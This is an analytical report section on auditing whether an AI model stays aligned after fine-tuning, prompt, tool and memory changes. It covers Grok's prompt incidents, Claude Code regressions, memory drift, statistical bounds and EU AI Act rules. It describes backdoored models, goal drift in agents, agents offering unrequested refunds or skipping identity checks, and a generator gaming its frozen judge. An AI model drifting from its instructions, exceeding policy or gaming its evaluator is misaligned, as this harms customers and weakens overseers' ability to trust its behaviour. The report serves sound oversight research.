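Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if certain problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe, a malicious trainer can give some models a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. This rules out a general method for certifying that any model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors. The result has little bearing on accidental changes, because the proof relies on someone hiding the backdoor on purpose. It therefore matters less to the developer who trained the March assistant on its own data than to a customer who bought the assistant from a stranger.

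### Large changes that leave alignment intact

Measured change can also be large when alignment has barely changed. Two earlier examples in weight space were reordering hidden units and making random changes within the safety basin.

Training can also change behaviour a great deal without making a model misaligned. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the controls received as much training as the misaligned models, on the same prompts or the same kind of task. Models trained on secure code became slightly less aligned, but did not show the broad misalignment that insecure code caused. Ranking these models by amount of training would not have separated the misaligned models from the controls.

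Some updates improve safety. When Roh and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on a random half of the spoken questions, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 2.9%. Training on a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%, so the result for one amount of data was a poor predictor of the result for a larger amount.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch estimated that only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during misaligned fine-tuning had to do with alignment. Most of the change was in things like style and persona, and alignment deteriorated last. If these shares simply add up, and the misaligned model's total change is 1.00, a model with all the same changes except the one in alignment would score 0.97. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide that difference.

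## What if behaviour changes while the weights stay the same?

The March and May versions of the support assistant have the same weights, but they can treat the same customer differently because the May update adds a memory.

### How the configuration reaches the model

Each time a customer writes, the scaffolding assembles one sequence of tokens. It typically contains the system prompt (s), tool descriptions (t), any retrieved documents (r), notes from memory (m), and the conversation so far (x). The model then computes p(y | s, t, r, m, x), the probability of a reply y given these inputs. Changing any of the inputs can change the probability of every reply.

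Changing the prompt can affect a model's behaviour as much as training does. In the earlier readout example, an update to the readout vector w raised the logit of "Sure", w · h, by 5. A new sentence in the system prompt leaves w unchanged but changes the activation vector h, because each layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If h changes by a vector e with w · e = 5, the probability of "Sure" rises by exactly as much as it did with the update to w.

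Some settings act outside this sequence. Temperature changes the probabilities after the model has computed them, and a filter can block a finished reply. A tool can also change while its description stays the same. Suppose the assistant's refund tool used to send a request to staff and now pays the customer immediately. The model may write the same tool call, but a mistaken call now costs money, and no measure of the model's weights, activations or outputs would show the difference.

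Measures that use only the weight files cannot detect any of these changes. The hashes match, and there is no weight update to project onto a danger direction or split into singular vectors. KL divergence, CKA and Diff Mining can reflect them, but only if the auditor runs each version on its own full input. To compare activations, the auditor could use the tokens of the customer's message, which appear in both inputs. The studies of CKA and crosscoders described earlier compared models with different weights, so it is uncertain how well those methods would work on one model in two configurations.

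### Two changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI called the change an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The employee had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day, and it began publishing its system prompts.

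Another incident followed within two months. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before the model received a post, and the update added old instructions to the input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later removed the old code, which had been live for 16 hours.

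xAI varied the instructions in experiments to find the cause, and blamed three lines. These were instructions to be blunt and not worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that together they made Grok follow the lead of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. Two of the three lines look harmless, so a reviewer who read them without running the model could easily have approved them.

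xAI's explanation may not be complete. Shortly before the incident, the company had also changed Grok's public prompt. As Fortune (2025) reported, the new text asked Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the Hitler posts to that change. Outsiders could read the public prompt, but reading it would not necessarily have revealed lines that other software added later.

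The New York Times ran a test that isolates the effect of the prompt better than either incident does. According to The Decoder, its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. If the API served the same weights throughout, the changes to the prompt caused the whole shift, but they were not enough to remove the left lean on abortion and discrimination.

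Retrieved text can have a similar effect even if nobody edits the prompt. In July 2025, Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's explanation and notes that xAI changed the prompt again to make Grok base its answers on independent analysis. Web pages that anyone could write were therefore part of the model's effective configuration.

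### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the interface appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
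- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. It removed the line on 20 April.

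InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the weights did not change. The API was also unaffected, so an outsider who ran the log-probability test on it every hour would have detected no change.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problems at first. The company tested the length limit internally for several weeks and saw no regression. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce.

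The complaints were about coding quality, and Anthropic does not report any change in the model's aims. But the deletion bug is a useful warning for alignment auditors, because a test that always starts a fresh session cannot trigger it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers receive.

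### Drift within a long conversation

A model's behaviour can also change over a conversation while its configuration stays fixed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures this by comparing a model's answer to a question x with no earlier context, p(y | x, ∅), to its answer after a context c, p(y | x, c). It makes the same comparison for the actions the model takes by calling tools, because a model may say one thing and do another. The context may contain deliberate persuasion by another agent, or just material the model read while doing research.

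An auditor can measure this change with the probe-set divergence described earlier in the report, varying only the context. A probe set that contains only opening messages measures behaviour at the start of a conversation and can't detect any change that later context causes.

Agents pursuing a goal can drift too. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, found that every agent it tested drifted more when tasks required adapting over a long period and other parties applied pressure. This was partly because agents became more prone to continuing patterns as their context grew. For example, if a model has bent a rule five times, its context contains five examples of that behaviour, which it may continue.

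Newer agents resist goal drift better, but they can still inherit it from weaker agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language models managed a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models held to this goal under pressure. But when researchers started them with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often adopted its drift and failed to correct course. If the developer replaces the support assistant's model and keeps the old notes, the new model could inherit bad habits in the same way.

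### How memory drifts

Memory carries such influences from one conversation to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways memory can go wrong.

Semantic drift happens when an agent repeatedly summarises its notes to save space. In the paper's example, a user who likes mildly spicy food is recorded as liking spicy food, then as loving very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. The support assistant's note might start as "refunded a damaged lamp after the customer sent a photo" and end as "refund damaged goods", which omits the photo that made the refund legitimate.

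Procedural drift happens when an agent repeats a method because it once worked. The agent may find a clumsy way around a temporary fault, save it as the standard procedure and never try the proper method again. If the assistant skipped an identity check because the checking tool was down and the customer left happy, a saved note about that success could lead it to skip later checks.

Goal drift is a gradual move away from the original instructions, caused by a bias in what the memory contains. If most of the notes are about customers who were pleased to get their money back, the assistant may start to treat pleasing customers as its goal, although the system prompt still contains the instruction to follow the refund policy. This can happen even if every note is accurate.

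Lam and colleagues propose keeping an append-only log of the original conversations and periodically correcting the working memory against it. If each rewriting of the memory adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewritings can reach Tε. With a correction every N rewritings, the limit is about Nε plus whatever error the correction leaves. For ε = 0.002, the error could reach 0.6 after 300 rewritings, while correcting after every seventh would keep it to about 0.014 plus the remainder. The theorem assumes that the correction works, which is the hard part. Their error measure, the distance between numerical summaries of the two texts' meaning, may barely change if "refund up to $50" becomes "refund up to $500". The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

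*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives experimental evidence that accumulated experience can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. In one test, researchers had a coding agent learn from experience and summarise its strategies in text, then compared how often it refused harmful programming requests with and without those strategies in its context. In another, they gave agents simulated records of past successes and failures, and both a language model and a person judged the responses. The agents' safety training became less effective as experience accumulated, and some agents pursued whatever had earned good ratings before. For example, one service agent offered refunds that customers had not asked for.

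In the customer-service tests, a specific incident in the agent's experience could change its behaviour abruptly, so a trend line is unreliable as a warning. If one unusually grateful customer can lead to the note that changes the assistant's behaviour, the assistant may pass every weekly test up to that conversation.

### Estimates from simulated agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives precise numbers for how quickly drift builds up, but they come entirely from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate on office automation, financial analysis or compliance checks. An Agent Stability Index combined 12 measures, such as the similarity of replies to equivalent requests, the order of tool calls and how often people had to step in. A score of 1 means perfect stability.

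In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Systems that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed human help about three times as often. Human intervention is one of the 12 measures, so systems with low scores would tend to need more help by definition. No language model ran in any of these workflows. The results follow from Rath's assumptions about how language models behave, although the paper's discussion of limitations reads as if the data came from real deployments.

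Even with real data, the index could hide an important change because, like CKA, it averages over many things. Each measure in its last group, which includes new kinds of error, contributes about 0.067 to the total. If the support assistant began making entirely new kinds of mistakes, and that measure fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93, and Rath's alarm goes off only below 0.75.

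Testers have few ready-made benchmarks to use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. One person classified the papers, and the search ended in April 2026.

### Finding the note responsible

The developer can measure the memory's effect by sending the probe set twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the June notes. Suppose a customer reports a late parcel, and the assistant offers a refund in 5% of replies with an empty memory and 40% with the notes. The total variation distance on that prompt is at least 0.35, and the KL divergence, with the empty memory first, is at least 0.33 nats. If the assistant rarely retrieves the relevant notes, this difference would barely affect an average over random prompts, so the probe set needs prompts that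 trigger retrieval of each important kind of note.

To trace a change to a single note, the developer can replay the conversation without that note's influence. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do this for memories that are malicious or misleading:

1. Restore the agent's state just before it chose an action, and let it continue as before.
2. Restore the same state, but have a language model rewrite one note to remove the suspicious instruction and keep the harmless facts.
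3. Let the agent continue with the same checkpoint, tools and random seed.
4. Compare the actions and outcomes, and repeat the pair of runs because agents vary.

Any consistent difference should come from the rewritten note. Reading the notes would be less reliable, because how strange a note looks may not show whether it changes the outcome. An agent that retrieves five notes needs five extra replays for each action, so Pan and colleagues train a second model to estimate the results during live use.

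Testing notes one at a time can miss causes that overlap. If two notes both encourage generous refunds, and either is enough to produce them, rewriting only one won't change the model's behaviour. The developer should also test with the whole memory empty, as in the first comparison.

### What would a verdict on a configuration have to record?

A verdict on a complete assistant would need a record of every part that can change its behaviour.

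| Part | What the developer can record | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | File hash | Nothing, while the hash matches |
| System prompt | The full text that reaches the model | Details inserted for each customer |
| Scaffolding | Code version and rules for dropping old context | Behaviour in situations the testers did not reproduce |
| Sampling, reasoning and filters | Every setting and filter version | Defaults that a provider controls |
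| Tools | Descriptions, versions and permissions | What an outside service returns or does |
| Retrieval | A copy of the documents and the search rules | Live web pages |
| Memory | A copy of the notes and the rules for using them | The notes, after any conversation |

The record should contain the assembled input as well as its separate parts. In July 2025, comparing the text entering Grok with the approved prompt could have exposed the extra instructions before users did. The developer also has to record how the parts interact, because Anthropic's deletion bug involved the program's context management, the API and the model's reasoning together.

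A system prompt stays the same until someone edits it, so the developer can approve one text and check for changes, but an assistant's memory is supposed to change every day. If the assistant has 200 notes and retrieves five at a time, about 2.5 billion sets are possible, and one more note adds about 65 million. Most would never occur, because the assistant retrieves notes that match the conversation, but testers cannot list in advance which ones will. Each customer may also have a separate memory, in which case no single copy represents the product.

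Freezing the notes would solve this, but the assistant would stop learning about its customers. A more practical verdict would cover a limited range of memories. The developer could cap the number of notes and let the assistant save order numbers and delivery preferences but not rules about refunds. It could then test many memories within those limits, including deliberately biased ones. An append-only log would let the developer reconstruct what the assistant had in memory on any date. The verdict would depend on the limits holding, and a customer could still get around them by phrasing an instruction as a delivery preference.

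January's testers examined an assistant without memory, so even if the March fine-tuning had never happened, their verdict would be direct evidence only about conversations in which the notes play no part. In the first days of May, that might be nearly all conversations, unless the memory feature also added its own instructions to the prompt. By June, the notes might play a part in almost all conversations.

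The developer can repeat January's tests with the June notes loaded. If the assistant fails only with the notes loaded, deleting them should restore its earlier behaviour at once and is much easier than undoing a bad fine-tune. If it passes, the result covers only the June notes, and the next conversation may add a note that hasn't been tested.

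## How should confidence in a verdict fall as change is measured?

A model's values can change a lot even when the measured change is small, so a low reading does not justify trusting the January verdict as much as before. The developer has to decide how much to trust it now, and three methods can help. A mathematical bound gives the highest failure rate that the measured change allows. Bayesian updating gives a probability that the model is still aligned. An expiry date sets a time after which the developer stops relying on the verdict until it runs new tests.

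### The worst case for a given divergence

Suppose January's testers saw no serious failures in 3,000 trials, which put the failure rate below about 0.1%. Since then, no category of reply can have become more likely by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the two models' outputs. If the developer has measured only KL divergence, it can use Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The March failure rate could therefore be as high as 10.1%.

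This limit is very loose for rare failures, because the inequality has to hold for every starting probability. Moving a probability from 45% to 55% takes a KL of about 0.02 nats, but moving it from 0.1% to 10.1% takes about 0.37. The developer can get a tighter limit by sorting replies into two outcomes, failure and no failure. Sorting cannot increase the divergence, so if p is the old failure rate and q the new one:

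q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(March ‖ January)

For p = 0.1% and a KL of 0.02 nats, the largest q that satisfies this is about 1.2%. If the developer had measured 0.02 nats with the January model first in the KL, the limit would be about 2.4%.

| KL, March first (nats) | Highest failure rate by Pinsker | Highest failure rate by the two-outcome bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
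| 0.02 | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 11% |
| 2 | 100% | 39% |

Ordinary fine-tuning can easily leave the range in which these limits are useful, as some of the runs in *Retaining by Doing* did.

The bounds cover every kind of failure on the tested prompts, including kinds that no grader was looking for. But they hold only for the distribution of prompts in the probe set, and only on average. An average of 0.02 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from 20 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest, and the model could have gone from almost never failing to almost always failing on that prompt. Because the measured KL is an estimate, the developer should use the upper end of its confidence interval in the formula.

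If the developer has a reliable grader, a direct test is usually better. Another 3,000 trials without a failure would bring the limit back to 0.1%, while the two-outcome bound can't go below the old rate even when KL is zero.

### The probability that the model is still aligned

A worst case does not show how likely the worst case is. To get a probability, the developer has to supply four numbers. These are invented for illustration:

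- after January, it is 95% confident that the assistant is aligned;
- each update has a 2% chance of breaking an aligned model;
- when an update breaks the model, the measure raises an alarm 60% of the time (its sensitivity);
- otherwise, it raises a false alarm 10% of the time.

Suppose the March update sets off no alarm. There are three possible histories:

| History | Chance before the reading | Chance of no alarm | Product |
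|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned in January and still aligned | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 | 0.9 | 0.838 |
| Aligned in January, broken by the update | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Never aligned | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The probability that the assistant is still aligned is the first product divided by the sum of all three, which is about 94%. An alarm would have lowered it no further than 85%, because breaks are so rare that only about one alarm in ten would come from an update that broke the model.

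The absence of an alarm cannot raise confidence above the original 95%. The measure compares the new model with January's, so it would also show no change if the assistant was already misaligned in January and stayed that way.

Now suppose the developer makes twenty updates, measures each one against the version before it, and never gets an alarm. The factor of 0.9 for each harmless reading appears in every history and cancels out. The weights that remain are:

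- still aligned: 0.95 × 0.98²⁰ = 0.634
- broken at some point: 0.95 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) × 0.4/0.9 = 0.140
- never aligned: 0.05

Confidence is then 0.634 / 0.824, or about 77%. Without any measurement it would be 63%, so the readings restore less than half of the confidence the developer lost. Even if every update were harmless, the chance of getting twenty readings without a false alarm would be only 12%.

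### The least known number

The result depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity, although this takes many updates to show:

| Sensitivity | Confidence after one update without an alarm | After twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 88% |
| 60% | 94.1% | 77% |
| 30% | 93.5% | 68% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 63% |

In the last row, the measure raises an alarm equally often for broken and harmless updates, so it provides no information.

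The assumed chance of a break matters at least as much. With a sensitivity of 60%, confidence after twenty updates would be 90% if each update had a 0.5% chance of breaking the model, and 51% if it had a 5% chance. But the developer can begin to estimate this chance by fully retesting a random sample of its updates. If the chance were 2%, it would need about 50 retests on average to find one break. It can also estimate the false-alarm rate from updates it has retested and found harmless.

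To estimate sensitivity, the developer needs examples of updates that broke a model's alignment, but it may never have seen such an update. Model organisms are the usual substitute. Some methods detect them very reliably, but experiments with the Activation Difference Lens showed that detection can become much harder when the training data are more varied. A sensitivity of 90% estimated on model organisms could therefore be far too high for the March update.

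Sensitivity may also fall as the model changes, because the test suited an earlier version. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this in an image generator that can also judge how well an image matches its prompt. They froze a copy of the judge and trained the generator to score well with it. The correlation between the judge's scores and those of a panel of three independent scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting version, measured by the square root of KL divergence.

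The judge's scores kept rising while scores on a separate test of how well the images followed their prompts fell by 7.6 points. The images still looked coherent, but a cat might face the viewer instead of the window, or a truck might turn into a van. On a likelihood measure, the new images also fell within the range that covered 95% of the starting model's images, so an alarm based on that measure would not have gone off.

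The decline was probably faster than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the training rewarded the generator for outputs that this judge rated highly. The support assistant's developer would run a similar risk if it trained the March model on scores from the same grader that January's testers used.

### Expiry dates

Giving a verdict an expiry date doesn't require measuring the new model. In New York City, a bias audit of a hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) calculates such a period, called the "verification half-life", for a model's calibration. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.10 at that level.

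Let λ be the fastest rate at which the average calibration error can change, and δ the largest change the auditor will accept. After time t, the error has changed by at most λt, so the verification holds until:

t = δ / λ

For a medical system with a drift of 0.01 a month and a tolerance of 0.02, this gives two months. For a financial trading system with a drift of 0.1 a week and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives 17 hours. Wang assumed these drift rates and did not measure them.

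The name is misleading because nothing halves. λ is an upper limit on the drift, so the model may remain well calibrated long after the guarantee ends. Wang's claim that the verification "becomes invalid" at this point is therefore too strong.

Renewing the verification can take thousands of examples with known correct answers. Wang's formula gives about 6,250 for each check of the medical system, or roughly 3,100 a month. If the auditor halved the tolerance, each check would need eight times as many examples and would have to happen twice as often, so the monthly total would be 16 times as high.

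Wang claims that an auditor who estimates only what has changed since the last verification can use 1,000 times fewer examples when the shift is a tenth of the usual tolerance. But the paper's own formula implies the opposite, because the number of examples grows with the inverse cube of the shift. Smaller shifts also take more examples to detect. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, detecting a shift of 0.02 takes on the order of 125 examples, while detecting one of 0.002 takes about 12,500.

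### Gradual decay and sudden failure

The half-life formula works only if drift has a known maximum speed. That may be reasonable for calibration when the world changes slowly around a fixed model, but much less so for alignment, which a single update can destroy. The ten harmful examples that broke Llama 2's refusals raised its compliance rate by 0.85 in one update. At that speed, with a tolerance of 0.02, the verdict would expire about one-fortieth of the way through the next update, so in practice the model would have to be tested again after every update.

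The time since the last verification is also a poor substitute for a record of changes. An assistant whose weights and configuration stay the same for a year has not changed, although customers may start asking it different things. If the developer releases ten updates in a week, a verdict from last month may already be badly out of date.

In the Bayesian example, confidence falls gradually, with a half-life of about 34 updates if nothing is measured. This decline describes what the developer knows about the assistant, which in each possible history remains aligned until one update breaks its alignment. A confidence of 77% therefore does not mean that the assistant is 77% aligned, or that problems will start small enough for someone to notice them early.

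Alignment could also decline gradually, as it does in some of the memory drift described earlier. The developer does not know in advance which pattern it will face. An expiry date can limit the harm from slow drift but offers little protection against a sudden break the day after a test.

### Small steps add up

The reference has to stay fixed because small changes accumulate. Twelve updates that each change the outputs by a total variation distance of 0.01 can put the latest version as much as 0.12 away from the January version. If the developer's alarm goes off at 0.05, no comparison between consecutive versions will trigger it.

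KL divergence can build up even faster, because for small updates in the same direction it grows roughly with the square of the total distance. Twelve steps of 0.001 nats each can therefore add up to about 0.144 nats, rather than 0.012.

The same thing can happen with failure counts. Suppose the true failure rate starts at 0.05% and rises by 30% with each update. After twelve updates, it is about 1.2%. In 3,000 trials, the last two versions would fail about 27 and 35 times on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. The January model would fail only once or twice, so comparing the latest version with it would leave little doubt that the failure rate had risen.

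Comparing each version with the verified January checkpoint also gives the developer more chances to detect a break. If the third of twenty updates breaks the assistant, the break can show up in 18 of these comparisons, but in only one comparison between neighbouring versions. If each of those comparisons had an independent 60% chance of detecting the break, confidence after twenty comparisons without an alarm would be 91% using the checkpoint, rather than 77% using neighbouring versions. But the misses are probably not independent. A measure that cannot detect a certain kind of break will miss it every time, and in that case confidence stays at 77%.

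A fixed reference will produce more false alarms over time, because harmless changes add up too. After a year of new products and changes in tone, the assistant may be far from the January version for reasons that have nothing to do with alignment. The developer can then compare neighbouring versions to find out which updates contributed most.

Only another version that has passed a full verification should replace the January reference, because a reference that follows the model without independent evidence can drift along with it. In another experiment, Chen and Pan trained their generator for five rounds and updated the frozen judge between rounds, using new images with the judge's own labels. Each update improved the judge's agreement with the independent scorers only briefly, and the best correlation in a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

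### A bias audit repeated over 13 months

In *Auditing a Moving Target* (November 2026), Facchini examined how long a real audit result lasts. Language models acted as venture capitalists. Each model read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their universities and their names, which suggested gender and origin. Facchini made 248,400 API calls in three rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

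The models favoured founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua over founders from less prestigious universities in the same countries. Only one of the four models from the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. Its average gap between the two groups had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. In standard deviations of the amounts, the gap had fallen by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37, and five weeks later it was 0.38.

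Other effects changed more. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names, but a year later this difference had disappeared. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that a combined change as large as the one observed would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. No single effect passed the strictest test, which grouped the results by founder name and corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the university gap shrank.

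The prompts were identical in both years, so they cannot explain the change. But the 2025 records omit the model name the API returned, and the outputs cannot show whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

Google and Mistral had retired two of the other three models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, from the service that Facchini used. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down in January 2027. The newer models from the same four companies also favoured elite universities, but not always in the same way. Founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding with DeepSeek's older model, and 33 points more likely with the newer one. Among founders who did get funding, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have reported an improvement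 and missed the wider gap in who got funded.

These results also show how hard it would be to choose a drift rate for the half-life formula. With a tolerance of 0.05 standard deviations, GPT-4.1's change over the year would give an expiry time of about six months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks without a change of name, which would give an expiry time of ten days. Facchini repeated each model's test only once over that interval, so part of this change may be variation between runs.

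### Would an alignment verdict last as long as a bias?

Facchini explains the results by distinguishing properties of a model class from properties of a single model. Many models share a class property, perhaps because they learned from similar data. The preference for elite universities seems to be a class property. It appeared in all 16 runs of the main pitch, with models from five companies, and in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches after correction for multiple tests. An auditor could reasonably expect the next model to have it too. But the size and form of the preference varied between models, so evidence about its size and form stopped applying when the provider changed the model.

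How long evidence lasts also depends on who controls the model. The support assistant's developer holds the weights, so it knows when they change. A company that rents a model depends on the provider for notice, and the providers in the study promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their own policies required six. Facchini calls the whole account "evidence anchoring". Most of it dates from after the first two rounds, so those rounds fit the account but don't test it independently.

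The study does not cover alignment, and there are good reasons to doubt that its reassuring finding, that a class property persisted, would carry over. The preference for elite universities is a common effect that shows up in the average of a few thousand calls, whereas an alignment verdict mostly concerns the absence of behaviour that may be rare or hidden. A bias that many models learned from similar data may well survive a change of model, but alignment depends much more on the particular training each model received. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with different random seeds showed that even two copies of one model that learned from the same examples can differ in alignment.

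Vulnerability to losing alignment may be largely shared across models. Fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened refusals in models from several developers, so it is sensible to expect the same risk in the next model. This is a reason for caution with every new version, but it doesn't support extending the January verdict to any of them.

A long record of good results would give only limited assurance about the next version. Suppose sixteen versions of the support assistant in a row passed a perfect alignment test, and each had the same independent chance of failing. The developer could then be 95% confident only that the seventeenth version's chance of failing was below about 17%.

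## When does the law treat a modified model as a new one?

The developer of the support assistant can retest whenever it likes, but a change can legally oblige it to retest, or at least to document the change or tell someone about it. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. For general-purpose models, the main question is how much computing power the modification used. For high-risk systems, it is whether the change affects legal compliance or the system's purpose.

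### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a company that modifies another company's model becomes the legal provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

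As an indicator of a significant change, the Commission uses training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The modification counts as significant if:

C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

Sometimes the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it. A fixed threshold then applies:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class;
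- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models, which is a third of the 10²³ that the Commission uses to identify them.

The fixed thresholds are usually stricter. For an original model that took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the ordinary threshold would be about 5.3 × 10²³, or 16 times the fixed one. A supplier that keeps its training compute secret could therefore make its customers legally responsible for smaller modifications.

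A modifier who becomes a provider does not always have to repeat an alignment assessment. For most general-purpose models, the duties are to document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a modifier, these duties cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model and reduce its systemic risks. Only these modifiers have a duty to test for anything like harmful aims.

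Few modifications currently meet the threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office, which supervises these models, assumed when the guidelines were still a draft that no existing modification was large enough to make anyone the provider of a model with systemic risk. The final text describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may revise them at any time. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, probably a misprint for the original date, 18 July 2025. The AI Office has also published answers to common questions about modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that these answers explain how duties may change depending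 on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system.

### Updates by the original provider

The one-third rule covers only modifications by someone other than the model's original provider. If the support assistant's developer trained the underlying model itself, the March update cannot create a new model, however much compute it used. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. Everything the provider later does to that model, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle.

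The European Commission gives a practical reason for this. Providers constantly compress models, merge their weights and train one on another's outputs, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the draft would instead have let a provider's own modification create a new model. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*, the draft treated a second large pre-training run by the same company as the start of a distinct model. Such a run probably still creates a new model, since the final text starts the life cycle there.

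The provider keeps its duties even when all later versions count as the same model. It must keep the documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's life cycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. For an alignment auditor, this is better than a rule that covers only new models, because the duty applies to every update, however small. But the guidelines let the provider decide how thoroughly to check each update.

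A customer's fine-tuning is harder to supervise. Suppose the developer had instead bought the model, and its March update stayed below the threshold. The original provider would keep its duties but might never hear about the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider, and advises providers to include notification requirements and audit rights in their customer contracts. A provider that has released its weights publicly would find such terms hard to enforce.

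When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, it may be unclear which of them has modified it. The Commission decides this case by case, and an important factor is who controls the weights.

### Testing the rule on a harmful fine-tune

Emergent misalignment is a good test of the compute rule because it can follow from very little training. In the experiment described earlier, Rao and colleagues misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on just 6,000 examples of risky financial advice.

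The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training compute of a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The model has about 14.7 billion weights, and its developer, Alibaba, reports pre-training it on about 18 trillion tokens. If each fine-tuning example has 500 tokens and training makes one pass through the data, fine-tuning uses 3 million tokens.

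| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
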